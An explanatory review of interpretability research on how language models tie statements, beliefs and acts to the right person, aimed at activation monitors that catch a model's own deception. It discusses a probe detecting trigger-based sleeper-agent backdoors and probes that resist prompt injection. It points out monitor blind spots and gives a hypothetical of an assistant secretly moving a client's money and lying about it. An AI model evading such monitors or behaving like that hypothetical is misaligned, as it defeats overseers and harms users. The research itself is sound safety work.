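# How language models internally represent who said, believes or did something

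## The questions at issue and how a network's activations are read

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes the probability of each word or part of a word that could come next. Developers train it on writing by many people, and for a chatbot they train it further to continue conversations as a helpful assistant. Most of this text involves several parties. A novel has a narrator and characters, a news article quotes people who contradict each other, and a chat has a user and the assistant. To predict such text well, the model has to distinguish the parties. For example, a character who was out of the room when someone moved the keys will look for them in the old place, even if the reader knows they were moved.

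Attribution here means representing a statement, belief or act as belonging to a particular agent or source. (Researchers who study the insides of these networks also use the word for scoring how much each input word influenced an output.) The practical interest in it comes from safety, because researchers hope to read a model's internal numbers while it works and catch it deceiving a person or misusing its access. But the same model writes crime fiction and summarises court records, so a useful monitor has to distinguish the model's own misconduct from misconduct it is only writing about.

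### One sentence in five frames

A narrator may report that a woman called Marta said, "I moved the client's money and told her the account was frozen." Marta may say it in a story without a narrator, such as a play script. A user may type it about himself. The assistant may write it while playing Marta in a game the user set up. Or the assistant may write it about its own tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate external software, after sending a transfer order to a bank's system and a false message to the client.

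An agent can relate to such a sentence in four ways. It can utter the sentence, which means just producing the words. It can believe what the sentence states. It can endorse the sentence, which means vouching for its truth and being answerable if it is false. And it can have done what the sentence describes.

| Frame | Who utters it | Who believes it | Who endorses it | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
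| A narrator reports Marta's words | The narrator, repeating Marta | Marta, if she was sincere | Marta; the narrator vouches only that she said it | Marta, if it is true |
| Marta speaks in a story | Marta | Marta, if she is sincere | Marta | Marta, if it is true in the story |
| A user speaks of himself | The user | The user, if he is sincere | The user | The user, if it is true |
| The assistant plays Marta | The assistant, as Marta | Marta, within the game | Marta, within the game | Marta, within the game |
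| The assistant reports its tool calls | The assistant | The assistant, if it has beliefs | The assistant | The assistant |

When the assistant plays Marta, only the words are the assistant's, and everything else belongs to Marta. A monitor that responds to who produced the words will therefore group the role-play with the real transfer, while one that responds to the topic will group all five frames together.

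Endorsement is the least familiar of the four relations. According to *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975), a speaker who asserts something commits himself to its truth, to being able to give evidence or reasons for it, and to believing it. A liar makes all three commitments without holding the belief. Endorsement in this sense doesn't imply approval of the act described, since a user can vouch for his confession and still regret the theft. It also doesn't require the act to have happened. A user who invents a crime to see how the chatbot reacts has still endorsed the sentence. An assistant can also act without making any statement, for example by moving money and never mentioning it.

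The sentence is also a confession. The lie it describes is the earlier message about the frozen account. If the assistant did send that message, the confession is true, so a detector of false statements should not flag it.

Sociologists have studied a similar problem in ordinary talk. Erving Goffman divided the speaker of an utterance into the animator, whose voice produces the words, the author, who composed them, and the principal, who is responsible for them. All three roles can fall to different people, as when a press secretary speaks words that a speech writer composed and the head of state answers for. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) applies the scheme to a boy called Chopper quoting another boy, Tony. Chopper is the animator, and Tony is a "figure", a character inside Chopper's talk. *Interactive Footing* (2007) describes a case close to the narrator frame, in which a woman tells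 a story about something her husband said and both count as speakers of the line in different ways. Goffman's roles cover speech but not whether anyone did the thing described, which is the relation that matters most for a monitor. His distinction between animator and author does apply to chatbots, because other software can put words in the assistant's turn that the model didn't generate.

### Using words and mentioning them

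Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to draw the distinction, and a phrase can be both used and mentioned. If a journalist writes that the court said the law "makes no sense", the quoted words state the court's view and record its wording.

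The distinction matters for software that filters text. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) concerns posts that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it. A classifier that misses the difference is more likely to mark the rebuttal as harmful. The distinction also works fairly well for the narrator frame, where quotation marks or a phrase such as "Marta said" separate her words from the narrator's.

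The distinction between using and mentioning words does not settle the role-play frame. When the assistant writes the sentence as Marta, it does not put the words in quotation marks or comment on them. "Money" means money, and "I" refers to the person who supposedly moved it. By the ordinary test, the assistant is using the words, just as it does when it reports a real transfer. Searle's account of fiction separates using words from asserting something with them. He held that words in a novel keep their literal meanings, but that the novelist only pretends to make assertions with them, without intending to deceive. Conventions shared with the reader suspend the usual commitments of assertion. In a first-person story, the novelist also pretends to be the narrator, as Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson making assertions about Sherlock Holmes. Other philosophers reject pretence as the account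 of what novelists do, but they also deny that a novelist is straightforwardly asserting the story. In the role-play frame, the assistant therefore uses words without endorsing what they say, and a test for quotation will miss this.

Searle also argued that no property of a text marks it as fiction, because the difference lies in the author's intentions. This makes fiction harder for a monitor to identify, since the same sentence could appear in a story or a sincere statement. A request for a story earlier in the chat is good evidence that the sentence is fiction. Whether a model has anything like an author's intentions depends in part on whether everything a chatbot writes should be understood as role-play.

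Searle also observed that people pretend to do one thing by really doing another. A child pretends to drive by really turning the wheel of a parked car. If a user's game gives the assistant a working connection to a bank, the assistant can pretend to steal by sending a transfer order that really goes through. The assistant has then made the transfer itself, even though the words are Marta's.

### The argument

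Could a monitor still distinguish a character's wrongdoing from the model's own by reading the network's internal state? The argument that it could has four premises.

1. Models bind properties to entities. After reading that Marta has the red folder and Joel the blue one, a model represents which folder goes with which person.
2. The binding extends to beliefs and speech. A model also represents that Marta thinks the account is empty and that Joel said otherwise.
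3. Models represent their own stance apart from the stances of the characters they read or play.
4. The signals that researchers use to detect wrongdoing carry that distinction.

If all four hold, researchers can distinguish a character's wrongdoing from the model's own. But any of them can fail even when the earlier ones hold. For example, a model could track Marta's beliefs perfectly and have no stance of its own to compare with them. Andreas (2022) came close to this view in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that models infer partial representations of the beliefs and goals of a text's author and of the people mentioned in it. He added that when a model is trained on writing by people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief. This reasoning best fits a model trained on raw text. Further training towards a single assistant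 character provides at least a candidate for the model's own stance.

The premise about detectors can also be false on its own. A model may represent who committed a theft, while a detector responds to theft regardless of who committed it.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with the text, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

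Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vector at each token position as a residual stream, a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and its effect is a sum:

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives weights to the tokens so far, reads from the positions with high weights, and writes the result to the current position. This is how information about Marta can reach the word "I" several lines after her name. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. As Elhage and colleagues noted, whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the stream can hold information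 that no later layer uses.

### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect activations from texts with known labels, such as "the user is speaking" and "the assistant is speaking", fit the probe, and test it on texts not used in training. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which limits how much of the answer the probe itself can compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends also training the same kind of probe on random labels as a check. If that probe does nearly as well, the original score is weak evidence about the network.

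A toy experiment by Andreas illustrates the method. He generated an encyclopaedia of 10,000 articles, each listing ten propositions from a single author. The authors were of three equally common kinds: some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both. The articles did not label the author's kind. He then trained a small network of an older design than the transformer to predict the text. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token recovered the kind of author for 98% of unseen articles, compared with about a third by guessing. Inferring the kind of author helped the network predict the next proposition.

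Probes require researchers to choose the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them, under a penalty for using many. A direction that stands for a concept is called a feature, and researchers usually label it based on the texts on which it is most active. These labels are a weak point for attribution, because a feature labelled "confessing to fraud" might respond to all five frames of Marta's sentence or only to some, and researchers can't tell which from the label. Barez and colleagues also warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal part in the network's behaviour.

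To find out what an activation does, researchers change it. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. A common method is to average the activations over requests that a model refuses, subtract the average over requests that it answers, and add the difference at a chosen strength to make refusals more likely. In a similar experiment with his encyclopaedia, Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average over articles by one kind of author, and 89% of what it then generated fitted that author's beliefs. Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, though Barez and colleagues point out that one intervention may disturb several features at once.

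An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more exact. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy one activation from the first run into the matching place in the second, and see what changes. Suppose Marta believes the account is empty in the first story and full in the second. If copying a single vector makes the model answer that she believes the account is empty in the second story, that vector encodes her belief in a form that later layers use.

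### Readable and used

A probe cannot establish that a network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a network has two activations, *t* and *o*. Let *t* be 1 when the text concerns stolen money and 0 otherwise, and let *o* be 1 when the assistant committed the theft and 0 when Marta did. Suppose also that later layers compute the strength of a warning to the user as 4*t* + 0*o*. If researchers copy *o* from a run in which the assistant stole into a run in which Marta did, the warning stays at 4. If the later layers instead compute 4*t* + 2*o*, the same copy raises the warning from 4 to 6. A probe reads *o* without error in both networks, so only the intervention shows whether later layers use *o*.

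Trained networks do contain information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested networks that judge how the meanings of two sentences relate, probing them for properties such as the tense of the main verb. Probes recovered a property about as well from networks whose training data made it useless for the task as from other networks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in an activation, but leaves open whether the network makes causal use of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats successful decoding as evidence that a network could use the information, which is weaker than evidence that it does. Interventions can also be inconclusive, since an unchanged output may mean only that the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

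This matters most for claims about what the network computes with, such as the claim that a model binds beliefs to characters or keeps a stance of its own. Testing them requires interventions. A monitor only has to read the signal, so a probe for *o* would make a good monitor even in the network that ignores *o*, as long as the signal stayed readable.

The usual metric for such a monitor is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The result depends heavily on the choice of negatives. For example, if the positives are the assistant's own thefts, a detector that reads only *t* has an AUROC of 1 when the negatives are chats about cooking, but 0.5 when they are stories in which Marta steals, because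 every comparison is then a tie.

The dependence affects real results too. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that developers trained to misbehave when a trigger such as the year 2024 appears in the text. Its makers took the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Finding out how the same direction would score a story about a saboteur would require a separate measurement.

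## How a model ties a property to the right entity

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. A model that represents only which names and countries appear in the text can't choose between Paris and Bangkok. To answer correctly, the model also has to represent that Alice goes with France and Bob with Thailand. Researchers call this binding, and the difficulty of keeping such pairs apart the binding problem. The first premise of the argument is that language models solve this problem.

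Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, pointed out that when the city Bob lives in is given only in the prompt, the model must represent that pairing in its activations. Bangkok is the capital of Thailand in every text, so training can store that fact in the weights. But Bob may live in Paris in the next prompt, so the model has to record his city as it processes the text.

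### Binding IDs

According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model attaches an abstract marker, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. It adds marker 0 to the activations at "Alice" and "France", and marker 1 to the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose marker matches his. The marker doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair, so Greg and Italy would also get marker 0 if they came first. The account says that the marker is a vector and that the model simply adds it:

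activation at "Bob" = content vector for "Bob" + entity binding vector 1

activation at "Thailand" = content vector for "Thailand" + attribute binding vector 1

The two binding vectors with the number 1 need not be identical. Later layers only have to treat them as a match.

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this account on LLaMA-30B, a model from Meta. One is factorizability, meaning that each activation holds its own piece of the information and nothing else that affects the answer. If the activation at "France" contains only the country and marker 0, overwriting it with the activation of the first country in another text, say Italy, should make the model place Alice in Rome and leave Bob where he was. The swaps had this effect. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations of both the first name and the first country, the model matched the new name to the new country. When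 asked about the old name, it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers.

The other prediction is position independence. A model could pair Alice with France merely because the two words are close together. LLaMA applies position information inside its attention layers, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other until they had swapped places. The model's answers hardly changed, whereas they would have flipped if the binding depended on position. When the countries were moved, the model gave somewhat more probability to whichever country now came later, regardless of whom the question was about. The accuracy figures below correct for this bias.

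The most direct test is to swap the markers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of the second name in each of 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first name. Because the names vary between texts, they cancel out, leaving the difference between marker 1 and marker 0. Adding this difference at "Alice" and subtracting it at "Bob" swaps their markers without changing the names. Alice's marker then matches Thailand's. Swapping the countries' markers too makes Alice's match France's again, which should restore the original answers.

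| Intervention | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' markers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' markers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The accuracies were near 0 because the model almost always gave the other person's city, which shows that later layers use the markers. If the intervention had only damaged the binding, the model would have guessed between the two cities and been right about half the time.

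The markers also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones from other texts. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own markers and 0.87 with markers from texts that list all the names before any of the countries. It was 0.80 with markers from texts about favourite foods, 0.71 with markers from texts about coloured shapes, and 0.31, about chance, with random vectors. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families showed the mechanism, and the interventions worked better in larger models.

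Tracking who said what to whom requires linking more than two terms. Feng and Steinhardt tested statements with three, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the swaps worked almost perfectly. But in each test the two statements shared a term (for example, both people came from Italy), so the model still had only pairs to match.

A model can also link two items without binding IDs, by storing one item in the activations of the other, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. They gave Tulu-13B a multiple-choice task in which the prompt assigns one letter to "Positive" and another to "Negative" and then shows a film review. If the model used binding IDs, the activation at the end of the word "Negative" would hold the word and a marker, and would be the same whichever letter the prompt had assigned. Replacing the activations at the ends of the options with those from a prompt with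 the letters reversed would then have no effect. Instead, the replacement almost completely reversed the model's answers, because the activations held the letter itself.

### Retrieval from longer lists

These experiments used two or three pairs. Their markers in effect number the pairs, as "first pair" or "second pair", and similar markers, called ordering IDs, appear in tasks about characters' beliefs. Retrieval by order is now called positional, which is slightly confusing because swapping positions had so little effect in the experiments above. The term refers to a place in the list, not a location in the text.

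Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether order is enough for lists of up to 20 groups. They ran two tasks on nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and eight more tasks on two of those models. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer then shows what kind of information the activation carried.

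| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention in transformers reads only backwards. The model computes the activation at "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so that activation can't record that Tim loves tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find a pointer to "Tim" at a later token and then follow it. To check that the copied activation held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that was missing from the first text. The model did not output "cod". Copying the activation one layer later, after retrieval, did make the model output "cod".

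With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the remaining ones fell on groups near the right place. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper and usually picked out a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

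score of group *i* = positional weight × bell curve centred on the positional group + lexical weight if *i* is the lexical group + reflexive weight if *i* is the reflexive group

The bell curve is wider for groups in the middle of the list. On one task with a small Gemma model, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

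For attribution, this suggests that a model reading a text with many characters will tend to confuse those introduced next to each other. Greater distance makes this worse, as filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, weakened the lexical signal and almost eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the very first group.

### When the pairing changes

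*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model updates a full record after each change in a text or waits until a question arrives. The texts described the contents of seven boxes and then put objects in, took them out or moved them. The researchers trained probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for which box an object was in had an accuracy below 0.3 on objects that the text mentioned, compared with about 0.12 by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 by chance. The activations at the earlier steps did not contain a running record either. The model gathers the information about a box once the question names it, so a monitor that checks partway through a text may find no up-to-date record of who has what.

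Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed from a box, the model marks the object with a tag that lowers the probability of naming it later. The tag the model uses is at the word for the object. When they erased the tag there, the model named the removed object again, but erasing the corresponding information at the box's number had no effect. The removal therefore applies to the object in every box, whichever one the instruction named. In the original test texts each object was in only one box, so this shortcut gave correct answers. They wrote 300 new texts for each of three cases where the shortcut should fail, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

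| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| The text removes a pill from Box 0, and another pill is in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

A similar mistake about people would be a serious attribution error. If Joel withdrew a claim that Marta had also made, a model that uses this shortcut might stop attributing the claim to Marta as well. Nobody in this line of work has tested whether this happens.

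Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. Interchange interventions on Gemma-9B indicated that the model keeps the original pairs. When asked about Box R, it redirects the search from R's marker to S's and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it. In that model, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole network and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

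Oh and Demberg also examined how these heads find the right marker. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens. In Gemma-9B, changing the marker in the query moved the head's strongest attention to the other pair in 47% of examples. Changing it in both the query and the keys made them match again, and attention moved in only 12% of examples, compared with 6% for random changes. Two Llama models relied mainly on the keys, and changing both did not cancel the effect. A tool that reads bindings from one model's attention heads may therefore need rebuilding for another model, even though both redirect attention in the same general way.

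### When the model names the wrong one

A model may answer wrongly because it never represented the right pairing, or because it did and failed to use it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a list of eight entities, each with its own task, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one entity's task. On questions that a model got wrong, a linear probe on its activations still found the right task about 32% of the time, averaged over the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight tasks at random. When the researchers kept the list but asked about a different entity, the probe's answer changed accordingly, which shows that it was not simply reading which tasks the text contained.

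The researchers then used disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a warning of error. This raised the AUROC by 0.079 compared with using the model's own confidence. The gain was only 0.025, which could be due to chance, compared with using a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers. That measure can also be computed without access to activations. The probe was more useful for correcting errors. When it disagreed with the model, the researchers steered the activations towards the probe's answer, which raised accuracy by 0.168 on average across eight models. The steering also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

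*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger version of the same pattern with an even simpler text. The text sets one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and the model must then give the first key's value. In 65% to 100% of errors on this task, models named another candidate value. For Qwen2.5-3B, with 256 filler tokens, a probe recovered the right value on 74% of these errors, compared with about 2% by chance. With 1,024 filler tokens, the model got 0 of 400 questions right. When the researchers restated the correct pairing every 128 tokens, it got 399 right. Restating the pairing requires already knowing it, so this result is more useful as evidence about the cause of the errors than as a way to fix them.

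A monitor that reads activations can therefore sometimes recover the correct pairing when the model's answer gets it wrong. But Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe did little better than the baseline on errors where a later instruction had overwritten the pairing, which fits the evidence that models keep no running record of changes. Such a monitor would also help less with larger models, because pairing errors are mostly a weakness of small ones. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the 16 models, answered 98% of the eight-entity questions correctly.

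### Reading out who has what

If binding vectors mark which tokens belong together, researchers should be able to read whole statements from a model's activations. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a tool to do this for the model Tulu-2-13B. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the tool should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

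The method of Feng and colleagues first uses ordinary linear probes to find names, countries, jobs and foods in the activations halfway through the network. It then attaches each country, job or food to the name with the most similar binding vector. Measuring that similarity is hard because an activation mixes binding with content. Feng and colleagues started from a text with two pairs and moved the binding vectors to their midpoints, so that the model matched countries to names only at chance. They then looked for changes to the activations that restored the correct answers. Let *x* be a small change at a name, *y* a small change at a country, and *F*(*x*, *y*) the probability that the model then answers correctly. *F*(0, 0) is 0.5, and *F* rises only when *x* and *y* point in directions that the model treats as a match. The second derivative of *F* with respect to *x* and *y* is a matrix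 that gives the strength of the match for any pair of directions. Because the method finds these directions from the model's behaviour, it isn't restricted to the binding vectors that occurred in the training texts.

The researchers trained the probes only on short template sentences and tested them on the same facts rewritten as stories and translated into Spanish. The overlap between the decoded statements and the true ones was within 10% of the overlap they got by asking the model directly.

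They also tested three cases in which the model's answers did not fit the text. In the first, the prompt contained an injected instruction that misled the model. In the second, the model had a backdoor, a hidden trigger from training that makes it answer wrongly. The third involved gender stereotypes about jobs. In all three, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), which proposes a rival account of binding, later reran the stereotype test. Asking the model directly worked well when the text fitted the stereotype, but accuracy dropped substantially when the text contradicted it. The propositional probes were less affected.

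This is the best evidence in this line of work that a model can represent its text correctly while outputting something else, which a deception monitor would need. But it covers only a small, closed world. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probing for propositions is far from open-ended, because it can't produce statements that nobody anticipated, and credits Feng and colleagues with partly removing that limit by assembling statements from separate concepts. They still had to supply the names, countries, jobs and foods in advance.

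The tool also does not detect the relation between a person and a property. It infers the relation from the kind of property, since in these texts a country is always where someone lives and a food is always what someone likes. This inference fails for the relations that matter to attribution. Marta may have moved the client's money, said that she moved it, or believed that someone else did. A tool that linked "Marta" to "moved the money" would give the same output in all three cases.

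### Who did what to whom

Acts raise a further problem, because two people can take part in the same act in different roles. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" link the same people to the same verb. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, examined how a single vector could keep such sentences apart. Adding a role vector to each word's vector isn't enough if the model then sums everything into one place:

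(doctor + subject) + (nurse + object) = (nurse + subject) + (doctor + object)

The binding ID account avoids this because the two entities occupy different token positions. To describe a single vector that represents the whole sentence, Zhang and McCoy used the tensor product representation, an older proposal that multiplies each word's vector by its role's vector and then sums the products. Changing the words' roles therefore changes the sum. They fitted this form to the activations at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", and it accounted for more than 60% of the variation in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The subject always came first in these sentences, so the fit can't show whether the models represent who acts or who is mentioned first.

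In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) separated a person's role from their position in the sentence. They used passives and other constructions to write sets of sentences in which the same person either acts or is acted on, and comes first or second in either case. They then trained linear probes on the residual streams of three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. When tested on pairs of people not seen in training, the probes identified each person's role almost perfectly.

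The same probes failed on the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that other researchers had proposed using for monitors because it translates easily into words. They did worse there than on a random part of the stream of similar size. A monitor that reads the workspace could therefore detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without detecting who plans to deceive whom, even though the model represents this elsewhere.

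Of these experiments, that one comes closest to testing how a model represents who did something. The people in it are characters in single sentences, and none of them is the model. The other tasks have at most 20 groups, and the longest texts are long because of filler sentences that mention no one to keep track of, whereas a novel or a long chat has many people to whom the same property could belong. None of the experiments includes reported speech. "Joel said that Marta has the red folder" contains one pairing inside another, so the model has to tie the folder to Marta and the claim about her to Joel.

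## How a model ties a belief to the character who holds it

The sentence "Joel said that Marta has the red folder" can be true even if the folder is in Joel's own bag. Joel may believe what he said while Marta knows she doesn't have the folder. A model that reads about them then has to represent their incompatible beliefs, as well as where the folder really is. The second premise of the argument is that models tie each belief or statement to the person who holds or makes it. The evidence for this is much stronger for beliefs than for statements.

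### The false-belief test

Psychologists use the false-belief test to study theory of mind, the ability to track other people's beliefs. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the test in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The tester asks where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of where Sally believes it is.

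To pass the Sally-Anne test, a model has to link a person, an object and a place, and leave Sally's belief unchanged when something happens out of her sight. Linking the object to its place is not enough, because the text pairs the marble first with the basket and then with the box, and neither pair includes Sally. If the model treats the second pair as an update, it loses track of where Sally thinks the marble is. If it keeps both pairs, it still has to determine which one matches her belief.

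Language models pass many of these tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of forty newly written tests as six-year-old children do. But small changes to the stories exposed shortcuts. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 could pass tests like this and still fail when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that such stories are common in training text, so models may also have learned the usual plot. A right answer therefore doesn't show that a model tracked anyone's belief.

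### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalToM, a set of stories in which one element can be changed at a time. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds. It also explains that characters form beliefs only by acting or by seeing an action, and that the answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief. If the question is about Bob, the correct answer is "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup.

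On their account, the model first assigns an ordering ID to each character, container and drink, numbering each kind separately in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get number 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get number 2. The model then copies the character's and container's numbers to the word for the drink.

To answer a question, the model uses what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It has already copied one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is at an earlier word, next to the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is at the later word where the model needs the payload. The pointer forms an attention head's query vector and the address forms a key vector:

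attention weight ∝ exp(query · key / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each of the two vectors. Because of the exponential, an address that matches the pointer clearly better than the others gets nearly all the attention, and the head brings that address's payload forward.

The question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" takes two lookbacks, both from the last token of the prompt to the word "beer".

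| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer at the last token | Character 1, container 1 | Drink 1 |
| Matching address at "beer" | Character 1, container 1 | Drink 1 |
| Payload | Drink 1 | The word "beer" |

The binding lookback retrieves only a number, which becomes the pointer for the answer lookback. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "character 1, container 2", which matches no address. Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode covers only questions with a match, so it does not show how the model arrives at "unknown".

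The model processes the story before it reaches the question, when nothing yet indicates which belief it will need. Prakash and colleagues suggest that placing addresses next to useful information prepares the model for many possible questions. This fits the evidence from tasks about boxes and their contents, where models also gather the relevant information only after they reach the question.

### An answer from neither run

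The main evidence comes from interchange interventions on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each test used 80 pairs of stories. In the most informative test, the first story is the one above, and the model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The second story reverses the order of the people and containers and changes the drinks. Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the run on the second story into the run on the first, one layer at a time.

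When they copied it after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs, so by then the vector holds the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was not the answer in either run and does not appear in the second story.

If the vector had carried the word "tea", the answer would have been "tea", and if it had carried the identities of Carla and the cup, the answer would have stayed "coffee". But if it means "the first drink", it leads to tea in the second story and to beer in the first. The lookback account predicts "beer", and a merely disrupted network would be unlikely to give that answer so consistently. But "beer" would also follow if the vector meant "first character, first container", so it took further tests to find out which numbers are stored where.

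| Vectors copied from the other run | Layers | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 34–52 | The first story's other drink |
| Last token | After 56 | The second story's drink |
| Both words for drinks | 33–38 | The first story's other drink |
| Characters and containers, with the words for drinks held fixed | 20–34 | The first story's other drink |

In the test on the words for drinks, the second story told the same two events in reverse order. The vector for "beer" therefore came from a text where beer was the second drink, and the copying changed its numbers but not the word. In the test on characters and containers, Prakash and colleagues had to keep the vectors at the drinks fixed, because otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer did not flip. The changes also cancelled out when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the markers of both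 names and countries.

The most relevant test for attribution changed only the character's number. The model had answered "unknown" because the question was about a container the character had not filled. After the change, it named the drink. The model therefore uses information about who filled the container as well as what is in it.

The interventions had the same effects in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of them on BigToM, a set of more varied stories. In one pair, the answer was "almond milk" for the first story and "thrilling plot" for the second. Copying the last token's vector from the second story into the first, between layers 33 and 51, changed the first story's answer to "oat milk", its other option. The vector again carried the answer's place in the order rather than its wording. But the model stored this information in different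 directions of its activations than in CausalToM, so a tool fitted to one kind of story might not work on the other.

### When one character can see the other

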